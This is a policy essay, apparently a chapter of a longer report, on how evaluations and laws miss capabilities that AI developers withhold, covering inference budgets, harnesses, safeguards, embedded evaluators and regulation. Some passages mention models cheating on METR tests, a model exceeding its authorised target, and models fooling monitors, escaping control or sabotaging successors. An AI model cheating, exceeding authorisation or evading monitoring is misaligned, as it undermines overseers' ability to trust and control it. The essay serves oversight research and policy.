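Google told the Journal in early 2023 that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products, and that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect because there was so much excitement. Later that year, The Information reported that the Bard team was preparing features in a week that might once have taken a quarter, and that legal reviews could take a day. Pichai said in October 2025 that ChatGPT's launch had been exciting because "the window had shifted", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot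 Too*.

Google reacted only when a rival's chatbot became popular enough to threaten Search. Meta had put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 online in August 2022, and Character had followed in September, but neither launch caused an emergency at Google. Meta's experience with Galactica, a model for scientific writing, even supported Google's caution, because Meta withdrew the public demo in November 2022 after three days of complaints about invented facts.

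Pichai also said that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". If so, ChatGPT may have brought the release forward only slightly, since Bard opened almost four months after ChatGPT. His claim has some support, because he had told staff in December 2022 that Google had a lot planned for 2023. But as chief executive he had an interest in saying that the company was nearly ready, and Google had already turned down or postponed a release several times. The evidence is strong that ChatGPT lowered the standard Bard had to meet, but it doesn't show how much longer Google would otherwise have waited.

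## What evaluations miss

Before August 2022, nobody outside Google could try LaMDA, so people had to rely on the company's account of what it could do. Today testers can use most leading models, sometimes before release. But they test a model under particular conditions, and its developer may run the same model under very different ones.

The same model can get different test scores depending on its inference budget, harness and safeguards. The *inference budget* is the most tokens, attempts, time or money the model may spend on a task. The *harness* is the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Safeguards, such as filters, block some requests.

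In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the tools, prompting methods and similar additions they surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a task each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

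$$1 - 0.98^n.$$

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 18% in ten attempts and 87% in a hundred. A tester who allows one attempt will therefore nearly always record a failure on a task that the model would usually solve if a developer paid for a hundred attempts.

The average cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of working. In a review of ways to score agents, METR (2026) credits this measure to Erol and colleagues. At $1 an attempt, the task with a 2% success rate costs $50 per success, which is a lot for solving a grid puzzle but very little for getting into a bank's network.

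Repeated attempts at a task are rarely independent, because a model that lacks a necessary skill lacks it every time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had instead had an independent 50% chance of success, ten attempts per task would have solved 99.9% of the tasks. In practice, ten attempts would probably have solved little more than two-thirds.

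GPT-5 may have been able to solve some of the tasks it always failed. METR normally runs each task six times, and a model with a 2% chance of success on each run would fail all six about 89% of the time. Six runs therefore can't distinguish a task the model will never solve from one it would probably solve at least once in a hundred tries.

Extra attempts also help only if someone can recognise the right answer. A hundred attempts at the 2% task produce about 2 right answers and 98 wrong ones. A checker that accepted every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones would let through about 7 answers, 5 of them wrong. METR quotes Brown and colleagues, who found in 2024 that the common ways of choosing among answers stopped improving after several hundred attempts when there was no automatic check.

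Hackers usually don't have this problem, since they can see whether a break-in has worked. This makes hacking tests especially likely to understate what a model could do with a larger budget.

### Hacking tests with larger budgets

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in March 2026, describes tests that AISI ran alongside the company Irregular. AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular let them take up to 1,000 turns. Older models tended to get stuck early, so a larger budget mostly added cost, but models from November 2025 onwards could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

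About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate increased by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. AISI warns that its samples were too small to give precise success rates, but they were large enough to show the upward trend.

The larger runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so a criminal could afford many of them. Testers have to pay more because they repeat many tasks with many models. At $10 a run, testing ten models five times each on 71 tasks would cost about $35,000.

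AISI also estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability (80% for hacking tasks), measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explained that AISI limits these tests to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare new models with old ones. It acknowledged that the results therefore understate what the models can do.

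Without the token limit, the newest models solved so many tasks that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. Even with the limit, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. It also solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit, so its earlier failures on that task came from a shortage of tokens rather than a lack of skill.

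AISI's *More compute, more capability* followed in July. It put the time horizon of the best models at about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because, as of May, the longest task in the set took an expert 12 hours. But the larger budget clearly lengthened the time horizon, and it also made progress look faster. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. If time horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the lower budget, for example, they would double about every 2.9 months at the higher one.

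A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long one. One of its tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a much higher limit, a late version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, but under the 2.5-million-token limit it would almost certainly have scored zero.

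### Where a larger budget doesn't help

Extra computation may improve hacking more than it improves most other tasks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of extra computation more widely in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI five sets of tasks, all with the same simple harness. Each model tried each task ten times, and in half of those runs they told it whether its answers were right. The table shows the average gain when they raised the computation budget above what published tests normally allow.

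| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | New budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
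| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two software tests are small partly because the usual budgets for these tests are already large. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on these tests by about 25%. HealthBench is a better example of extra computation not helping, since a budget about 600 times as large made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result is less certain because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

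On Humanity's Last Exam, further tries added 25.2 points to the models' first-submission score when testers told them whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 points without that feedback. A programmer can often get similar feedback by running the code, but someone asking an open question about history can't, so the higher score would overstate how well the models perform for that person.

Even the lower figure is a little too high, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right, including one the model later replaced with a wrong answer. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most of the tests.

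Scores also depend on whether a model spends its budget on one long run or several shorter ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, one long run solved 42% of the questions on average, while ten shorter runs with the same total budget solved 61% between them. On FrontierMath, splitting the budget raised scores by less than 3 points on average and lowered them for three of the newer models.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares agents at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens using Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means winning ten times for every loss. Making ten times as many independent attempts and keeping the best result gains exactly 400 points, because the larger batch will contain the best result ten times out of eleven. The agents' long runs eventually improved more slowly than this, and from then on it was better to start new runs. That point differed between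 agents and tasks, so a tester who tries only one way of dividing the budget can easily underestimate a model.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons mostly cover software tasks and are usually given at 50% reliability. For each new model, METR tries harnesses on a small practice set of tasks and picks a suitable one. It then runs the model on the main set under token and time limits, and checks afterwards whether those limits were high enough.

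METR has found much less benefit from larger token budgets than AISI has. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest limit to date, but saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. METR (2026) also raised Claude Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed. AISI notes that the large gains in its hacking tests may not apply to all software work. In addition, the models METR checked were from 2025, and AISI found that newer models gained more from large budgets.

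The choice of harness made little difference in METR's tests. METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with those from its own simpler harnesses. When it repeatedly resampled the data to allow for chance, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%. Anthropic and OpenAI had designed these products to work alongside a person, which may have been a disadvantage when the agent worked alone. GPT-5 ended many runs by offering to make further changes, although there was no user to reply.

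Other researchers have found that a harness affects cost and speed more than ability. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that the choice of harness changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40, while success rates for the same model stayed within 8 points. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models did much better in the Codex harness than in Terminus-2 under the default time limit, but most of the gap disappeared when the models had more time. A slow harness and a tight time limit can therefore make a model look less able than it is.

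These time horizons are also imprecise. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to almost 6 hours. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to nearly three and a half hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length.

Cheating can make the figures even less useful. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of about 11 hours if METR counted the model's cheating as failure, and over 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR didn't consider either figure robust.

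### One model, two scores

The harness mattered far more on ARC-AGI-3, the game test in which the model has to work out the rules. ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. The standard one gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses long conversations.

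*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize results from November 2026 in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapter. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 62.7% and 99.9% in September. The score improved clearly with the standard harness but barely with the adapter, because the older model was already near the maximum.

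The September tests show how much the minimal interface lowered the model's scores. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning the testers asked for. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. On games it solved with both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens with the adapter.

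More reasoning didn't necessarily cost more. With the standard harness, the run at maximum effort scored 62.7% and cost about $26,000, while the run at low effort scored 17.5% and cost $38,000. The model probably made more moves when it reasoned less about each one.

The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the adapter gives a better idea of what a model can do for customers who use all its features. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 30 points lower on the standard harness, which therefore understates what customers can already get. The gap doesn't reflect a withheld capability, because the adapter relies on features OpenAI offers and ARC Prize has published its testing software.

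### Testing the product understates what the developer can run

A tester who uses the public version of a model also has to deal with its filters, and with Claude Fable 5 some of the answers come from the older Opus 4.8. Suppose Fable 5 would score 80% on a hacking test, Opus 4.8 would score 40%, and the filters caught 90% of the questions. The measured score would be

$$0.1 \times 80\% + 0.9 \times 40\% = 44\%,$$

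which is mostly a measurement of Opus 4.8. If the filters caught only half the questions, the score would be 60%, although neither model had changed. A tester who knew which questions Opus had answered could report them separately. But the remaining questions might be easier or less dangerous than the rest, so they wouldn't give a fair score for Fable 5 either.

Developers can test their models without safeguards. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview mentions a "helpful only" version with no safeguards, which the company used for some of its assessments of dangerous abilities. Most of the other results in the document come from the final version with safeguards. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of whether models go beyond their instructions. Without the safeguards used in the product, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48%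 of the time. That figure is better evidence about the underlying model than about what customers would have seen.

The developer may also have a better version of the model than the one it gave the testers. AISI tested one version of Mythos Preview, then received a newer one that did better. The newer version was the first to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's other simulated network attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Both versions had the same name, so a reader who saw only the earlier results could easily have assumed they still applied.

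These differences can add up. A developer can run an unfiltered internal version with a large budget and a purpose-built harness, while an outside tester may have none of these. The combined effect is hard to estimate because testers usually change only one thing at a time and the gains may overlap. For instance, a better harness may reduce the need for a large budget.

### Headline results overstate what customers can buy

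Developers announce their best scores, which can lead people to overestimate what the released model can do. The clearest example is o3-preview, which did far better than the o3 that customers got. Readers of the December 2024 announcement could not know how much of that ability they would be able to use.

GPT-6 Astra's headline score was easy to misread, even though the model was going on sale. OpenAI's launch announcement featured a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely shared comparison put this beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness. With the standard harness for both models, the scores would have been 62.7% and 7.8%. That is still a huge improvement, but Astra's score would have been more than 37 percentage points below the maximum.

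ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on launch day, but short summaries tend to leave out such details. The main ARC-AGI-3 column in ARC Prize's own results table lists GPT-6.2's score as 100.00% without showing which harness produced it.

A high price can also make a result less useful to customers than it sounds. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or around $340 a game if the test had the same 55 games as an earlier round. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Customers can buy this ability, but they wouldn't use it for work that a person could do for so little.

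### Results too expensive to show

Cost limits can keep results off a leaderboard. In June 2026, ARC Prize's leaderboard showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, according to its notes. The more expensive o3-preview run, at an estimated $456,000 for 100 puzzles, would have cost about 46 times the limit. The cheaper run, at about $2,600, would have qualified, so someone who relied on the leaderboard would have seen its score of 75.7% but not the 87.5% that the same model reached with more attempts.

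After Claude Opus 4.8 used more than $10,000 on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize said it would set a maximum cost for each game in future. It has good reasons for this limit, since it regards efficiency as part of intelligence and, as a nonprofit, has to control its spending. But if a model needs a lot of computation to work out a game's rules, the limit can end the attempt before the model succeeds, and the result is recorded as a failure.

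By September, ARC Prize had either dropped the $10,000 limit or made an exception. It published GPT-6 Astra runs that cost between $17,000 and $50,000, and said it would put results from both harnesses on the leaderboard.

Other tests limit the number of turns, the time or the tokens a model can use, which can have the same effect, and readers may not know about these limits. In March, AISI found that some organisations reported such limits but many still didn't. Without that information, a low score could mean either that the model couldn't do the task or that it reached a limit before finishing.

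### Plotting scores against cost

The simplest remedy is to replace the single published score with a curve that shows how results improve as more is spent on running the model, and whether they had levelled off when the test ended. ARC Prize already plots scores against cost, and AISI now tests leading models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks.

METR's review suggests several ways to summarise such a curve. One is the cost of reaching a fixed score, which is useful for tracking prices over time but doesn't work if the model never reaches that score. Another is the "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person given the same money. This suits the common pattern where agents do better on small budgets and people do better on large ones, but it stops working once the agent does better at every budget.

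A curve still depends on how the tester produced it. Stopping a long run halfway can give different results from giving the agent half the budget at the start, because an agent told it has a week may spend the first day planning. Each curve also covers only one combination of harness and safeguards, so a full evaluation would need a separate curve for each.

### Extrapolating from cheaper tests

Testers can try to extrapolate a model's success rate beyond the largest token budget they can afford to test. AISI gives a hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between the two, so each doubling adds around 5.4 percentage points. If this continued, the model would reach 50% at about 650 million tokens, 13 times the largest budget tested.

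That estimate could be badly wrong. Some curves flatten, as McFadyen and colleagues found with HealthBench and with older models on FrontierMath. *When Agents Slow Down* found that the gains from a longer run eventually shrink, so extending the steep part of the curve in a straight line would overestimate performance. A forecast could also be too low if a model solves the hardest tasks only after a very long search.

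Testers can check an extrapolation method by setting aside their most expensive results and seeing how well the method predicts them from the cheaper ones. AISI is working on such forecasts, and on ways to identify the smallest budget that gives a reliable result. A method that worked well up to 50 million tokens might not work at a billion, the number one recent model used on a test that involved rebuilding existing software. At the same price per token, a billion-token run would cost 20 times as much as a 50-million-token run, so few organisations could check many runs that large.

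### Evaluators inside the companies

Better curves don't help if the developer withholds its best model or harness from outside testers, who may have to take its word about what it has shared. For METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any internal tools or methods known to improve the model's results drastically, but METR hadn't verified this. METR's forecast allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using a similarly capable model internally for some time before the release. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

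Since then, both companies have given some evaluators much better access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees had access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

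In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its findings independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

People inside a company can much more easily discover that it has a stronger model, or that its engineers get better results with an unpublished harness. They may also be able to test a model without its filters. But six people can't examine everything at a company the size of Anthropic, and OpenAI's assessors can examine only what their agreements cover. Both arrangements also require the company's consent.

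Redactions could be a particular problem for measuring withheld capabilities, because the most useful facts are often commercially sensitive. For example, an embedded evaluator might be able to see what Mythos Preview cost to run but not publish the figure.

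## What laws and thresholds catch

METR and the other embedded evaluators can work inside Anthropic and OpenAI only because the companies agreed. A law can require a company to report on models it hasn't released, but legislators have to choose what triggers this duty. The trigger could be training a model with a certain amount of computation, finding a dangerous ability in a test, selling the model, or using it inside the company. Most current rules combine several of these.

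### What sets off each set of rules

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than $10^{25}$ operations (single calculations, such as an addition). Regulators can also designate a model because of its capabilities. Most of the resulting duties start when the developer places the model on the EU market.

Internal use may count as placing a model on the market under the EU AI Act. The Act also covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, as Kwon and Casper explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). Under Recital 97, one of the Act's explanatory notes, a model that its developer builds into such a system should count as placed on the market. Most internal models would qualify, because staff usually need to connect a model to tools and company data before it can do much for them. Ord's *Inference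 Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) takes the narrower view that oversight starts only when the model reaches the EU market. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that key boundaries remain untested. A recital can guide how courts read a law but can't create duties by itself. The Act may also not apply to a model that only staff outside the EU use.

A voluntary code of practice sets out detailed requirements for developers that sign it. They must assess risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents even if they never release the model. When they place a model on the market, they must also give regulators a detailed report on its abilities. Kwon and Casper conclude that for an internal model, regulators would mainly see the company's general safety framework. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, under which the internal model would count as placed on the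 market and the detailed report would presumably be due.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer must publish a transparency report before it makes a new model available to outsiders.

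Large developers must also review their assessment of catastrophic risks before using a model "extensively internally", and every three months they must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. The law doesn't define "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff using the model, the amount of computation or how much the company relies on the model's work.

New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register by then, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). From that date, none of them may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure*. This requirement applies unusually early, during development,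 but the register identifies companies rather than their internal models.

The fines are small for companies of this size. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. At retail prices, OpenAI's search for the Navier–Stokes proof would have cost about $6 million, twice the higher cap.

Both state laws also require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. These frameworks mostly rely on *capability thresholds*, such as the ability to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. The company sets the thresholds, chooses the tests and decides whether a model has reached a threshold. It can be cautious in these decisions. For example, *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't show that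 the model was far enough below a threshold.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that a later version of Anthropic's policy contains almost no meaningful commitments about releases. Anthropic has to make a good argument that a model is safe, but it also judges whether the argument is good. It held back Mythos Preview even though its policy didn't require it to, so in that case at least, the company's judgement mattered more than its written thresholds.

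### Three withheld capabilities under these rules

The table shows which duties three cases would trigger, assuming that the models exceed the compute thresholds and the developers are large. In the first, a company already sells a model but lets its own researchers run it with 100 times the inference budget. In the second, a company has a stronger model that only its staff use. In the third, a company has finished a feature but switched it off for customers, as Meta did with the face recognition code in its phone app.

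| Rules | Sold model with 100 times the budget | Stronger model for staff only | Finished feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | New assessment and updated report, if the developer considers the change material | Probably risk assessment and incident reports; unclear whether the detailed report is due | Usually none until someone uses or sells it |
| California's SB 53 | Quarterly summary of any internal-use assessment; unclear whether the larger budget requires a new disclosure | Review before "extensive" use, quarterly summaries and incident reports, but no public report | Usually none |
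| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, plus the developer's registration | Usually none |
| Companies' own frameworks | New tests, if the company's criteria call for them | Tests and safeguards, if the framework covers internal use | None, unless the feature adds a danger the framework lists |

Of the three laws, only the EU's has rules that mention larger inference budgets. Its code of practice lists an increase in inference compute among the changes that can require a new evaluation or an updated report, but the developer decides whether the change is material. A developer could double the budget seven times, increasing it more than a hundredfold, and consider each doubling too small to report. AISI's tests with larger budgets suggest that the total increase would probably matter a great deal, at least for hacking.

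The staff-only model is the best covered of the three, but mostly through confidential reports. The public might learn little about it before release.

The laws mostly don't cover features that are switched off, which makes sense given their purpose. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that New York defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Face recognition in smart glasses could help a stalker, but the harm would hardly reach that threshold. A feature that staff can use but customers can't, such as a much longer context window, is closer to the case with the larger budget. The law can also push a developer to switch a feature on, as the EU's rules on marking AI-generated text may do with watermarks.

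### Why training compute misses inference

Ord, who wrote the report for the research group GovAI, distinguishes inference at deployment from inference during training. Inference at deployment is the computation a finished model uses on a task. During training, a developer can have a model work at length on problems, then train it or a successor on the results.

Training-compute thresholds leave out inference at deployment altogether. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that ten times more inference can improve performance as much as three to ten times more training. If training took $T$ operations and the developer raises the inference budget by a factor of $b$, the model performs roughly like one trained with

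$$T \times b^{a}$$

operations, where $a$ is between about 0.5 and 1. Take a model trained with $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, half the EU's limit. With 100 times the budget, it could perform like one trained with $5 \times 10^{25}$ to $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, but for legal purposes it would still be under the limit. The gains often level off after the budget has grown a few thousandfold, so the formula is no use for very large increases.

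Adding inference to the legal total wouldn't solve this. A model with a trillion active weights does about 2 trillion operations for each token. If the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was that size, the 130 billion tokens its agents wrote took about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, a quarter of one percent of California's threshold. So even a very large search on one problem can add almost nothing to the training total. A rule meant to catch heavy search would have to be based on the compute budget for each task.

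Inference during training, by contrast, can improve the model itself. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google DeepMind. It searched through possible moves before choosing one, then trained its network to predict the results of the search without searching. The improved network guided the next round of searches, and the developers repeated the process. The finished program had an estimated rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. The network could therefore play at a professional level without search, although it had started with no knowledge of Go.

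When Ord wrote, it was unclear whether language models could improve so far in the same way. If they can, a threshold should count the computation this uses, because it is part of training. California and New York include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in their totals. But if the EU's duties start only when a company sells the model, the company could improve it many times before regulators got a detailed report.

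### The case for keeping compute thresholds

Training compute is a practical measure because developers know roughly how much a run will need before it starts, whereas they can't test a model's abilities until it exists. Compute is also cheap to check, since an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran, while a good set of hacking tests can cost tens of thousands of dollars. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes compute as an advance proxy for biological abilities, though it considers capability thresholds a better guide to risk.

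These thresholds work best as a first filter that lets regulators ignore most models and look closely at a few, which is why Ord would keep them. Models trained with the most compute are still likely to be the most capable, and they also gain from larger inference budgets.

Leading developers' withheld models probably escape scrutiny mainly because they don't meet conditions other than compute, such as release to outsiders or "extensive" internal use. These developers' newest models are likely to be well over both compute thresholds, since Ord estimates that xAI used about $10^{26}$ operations in 2025 just for the later stages of training Grok 4. The models that fall below the thresholds are mostly smaller ones that someone runs at great expense on a few tasks.

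Ord suggests two ways to catch the smaller models. Regulators could set a lower threshold, perhaps $10^{24}$ operations, for models trained to reason at length, though this would make the rules more complicated. They could also rely more on capability tests with large inference budgets. The EU could do this under its existing law, but California couldn't. Capability tests would bring back the problems of choosing a budget and a harness, and the developer would still have to let testers use its best version.

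### What companies could disclose

Regulators mostly depend on companies to tell them about internal models. Users, researchers and journalists may find faults in a released model that the developer didn't report, but Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model gets no such scrutiny. California receives summaries rather than test results, and neither state law provides an independent way to check them. Staff may also change an internal model every day, so a model assessed in January could be much more capable by March even if no single change met the company's own criteria for disclosure.

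*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how well their internal models do on tests of AI research, what share of the company's internal inference the models use, how long they work without a person steering them, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Companies would also disclose attempts to fool their monitors, forbidden uses and the number of employees with access. They would report test scores after every major update, or every 90 days if that came sooner.

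The proposal covers any model that a company uses to build or run its AI systems, even if customers can buy the same model. It would therefore include the model that a company sells but runs internally with 100 times the budget. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as use exclusively within the company, which excludes that case. A total for internal inference doesn't show how much inference a company uses on each task, so it would also be useful to ask for the largest budget per task.

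Companies have reasonable objections to reporting. A report could reveal a new training run to rivals months before release, or show them where a company uses AI in its own research. Rivals might also speed up if they learned that a competitor had moved much of its computing to internal work. An attacker, or a model trying to escape control, could use details of the monitoring to get around it.

Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted auditors, sometimes after a delay. This seems a good answer to most worries about trade secrets. Companies already publish some such figures. For example, Anthropic has said its staff became four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview. Outside access can also improve security. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several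 new vulnerabilities.

Reputational concerns are harder to address, because a company may not want even a regulator to know how little its staff supervise their AI agents. Charnock and colleagues admit that confidentiality can't fully remove this concern. Confidential reports also do little for forecasters and outside researchers, who would still have to guess how far internal models are ahead of released ones.

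### A waiting period before a model helps build the next one

In late November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed federal rules that would apply well before a model is released. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. In passages quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he says companies should have to assess risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block either step if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

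Amodei also wants a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. This is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own models. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that this is much shorter than the period Amodei recommended, though he said the company might lengthen it. Anthropic also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up.

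The pause on releases could make Anthropic's newest models less visible to the public. California requires a transparency report only when a company makes a model available to outsiders, and the EU may not require its detailed report for an unreleased model either. Anthropic's researchers can still use a new model to develop its successor after two weeks. The METR staff inside the company may make up for some of the lost scrutiny.

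Forecasters expect the waiting periods to have a modest effect. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay that automation by about two weeks if it applied throughout a period of rapid AI progress. The six-week training delay would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues.

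Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are longer than the waits, presumably because every new model has to wait. They are limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped slowing down might provide "an extra year or two", far more than either estimate. But both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they don't provide independent evidence.

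A company could also weaken the rule by releasing improvements to its staff in small steps, none of which made a model "significantly" more capable. Lifland's estimate for the longer wait assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement. A company that gave an existing model 100 times the inference budget wouldn't have to wait at all, unless regulators treated the larger budget as a new model.

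### Requiring public release first

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further and proposes that a company shouldn't be able to use a model to build its successor until the public has had that model for at least 90 days. The public version could have filters. In his example, Anthropic could have used Mythos for AI research only if Fable was also available to the public.

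Patel's amendment would have been stricter in that case. Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. If the clock had started then, the company's 14-day wait would have ended on 10 March, and Amodei's longer one between 25 April and 25 May. Under Patel's amendment, the 90 days would have started with Fable 5's release on 9 June and ended on 7 September, or later that month if the government's suspension had stopped the clock.

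Under the amendment, the revenue side of the release rule would also include the value of being allowed to use the model in research, which could be much larger than the model's sales. Few companies would then hold a model back because it was expensive to support or might embarrass them. But a company could technically comply by charging an absurd price or allowing one question a day, so the law would have to define public release carefully. The company's staff could also still have larger budgets, better tools and an unfiltered version.

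Patel mainly argues that if a model isn't safe enough for the public, using it to build a more powerful model is even more dangerous. This is convincing when the danger comes from the model itself. A model that deceives people or tries to escape its restrictions could do more harm inside the company, where it may face weaker safeguards and have access to source code and training runs. A public release might also reveal such faults sooner, because many more people would use the model.

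The argument is weaker when the danger comes from users. A perfectly obedient model could help a customer attack a hospital, but it would be much safer if only vetted employees with no wish to do so could use it. Suppose one person in a million would use a model to build a weapon. A service with 700 million users would have about 700 such people, while a company with 5,000 employees would probably have none. Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview mostly because of the risk of this kind of misuse.

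Patel accepts that companies need time to build filters against misuse before a release. But he argues that if a company's monitors can't catch a customer making a biological weapon, they can't be trusted to catch AI agents sabotaging the next model. He therefore thinks a company would have to solve the problems of public release even if it kept the model private.

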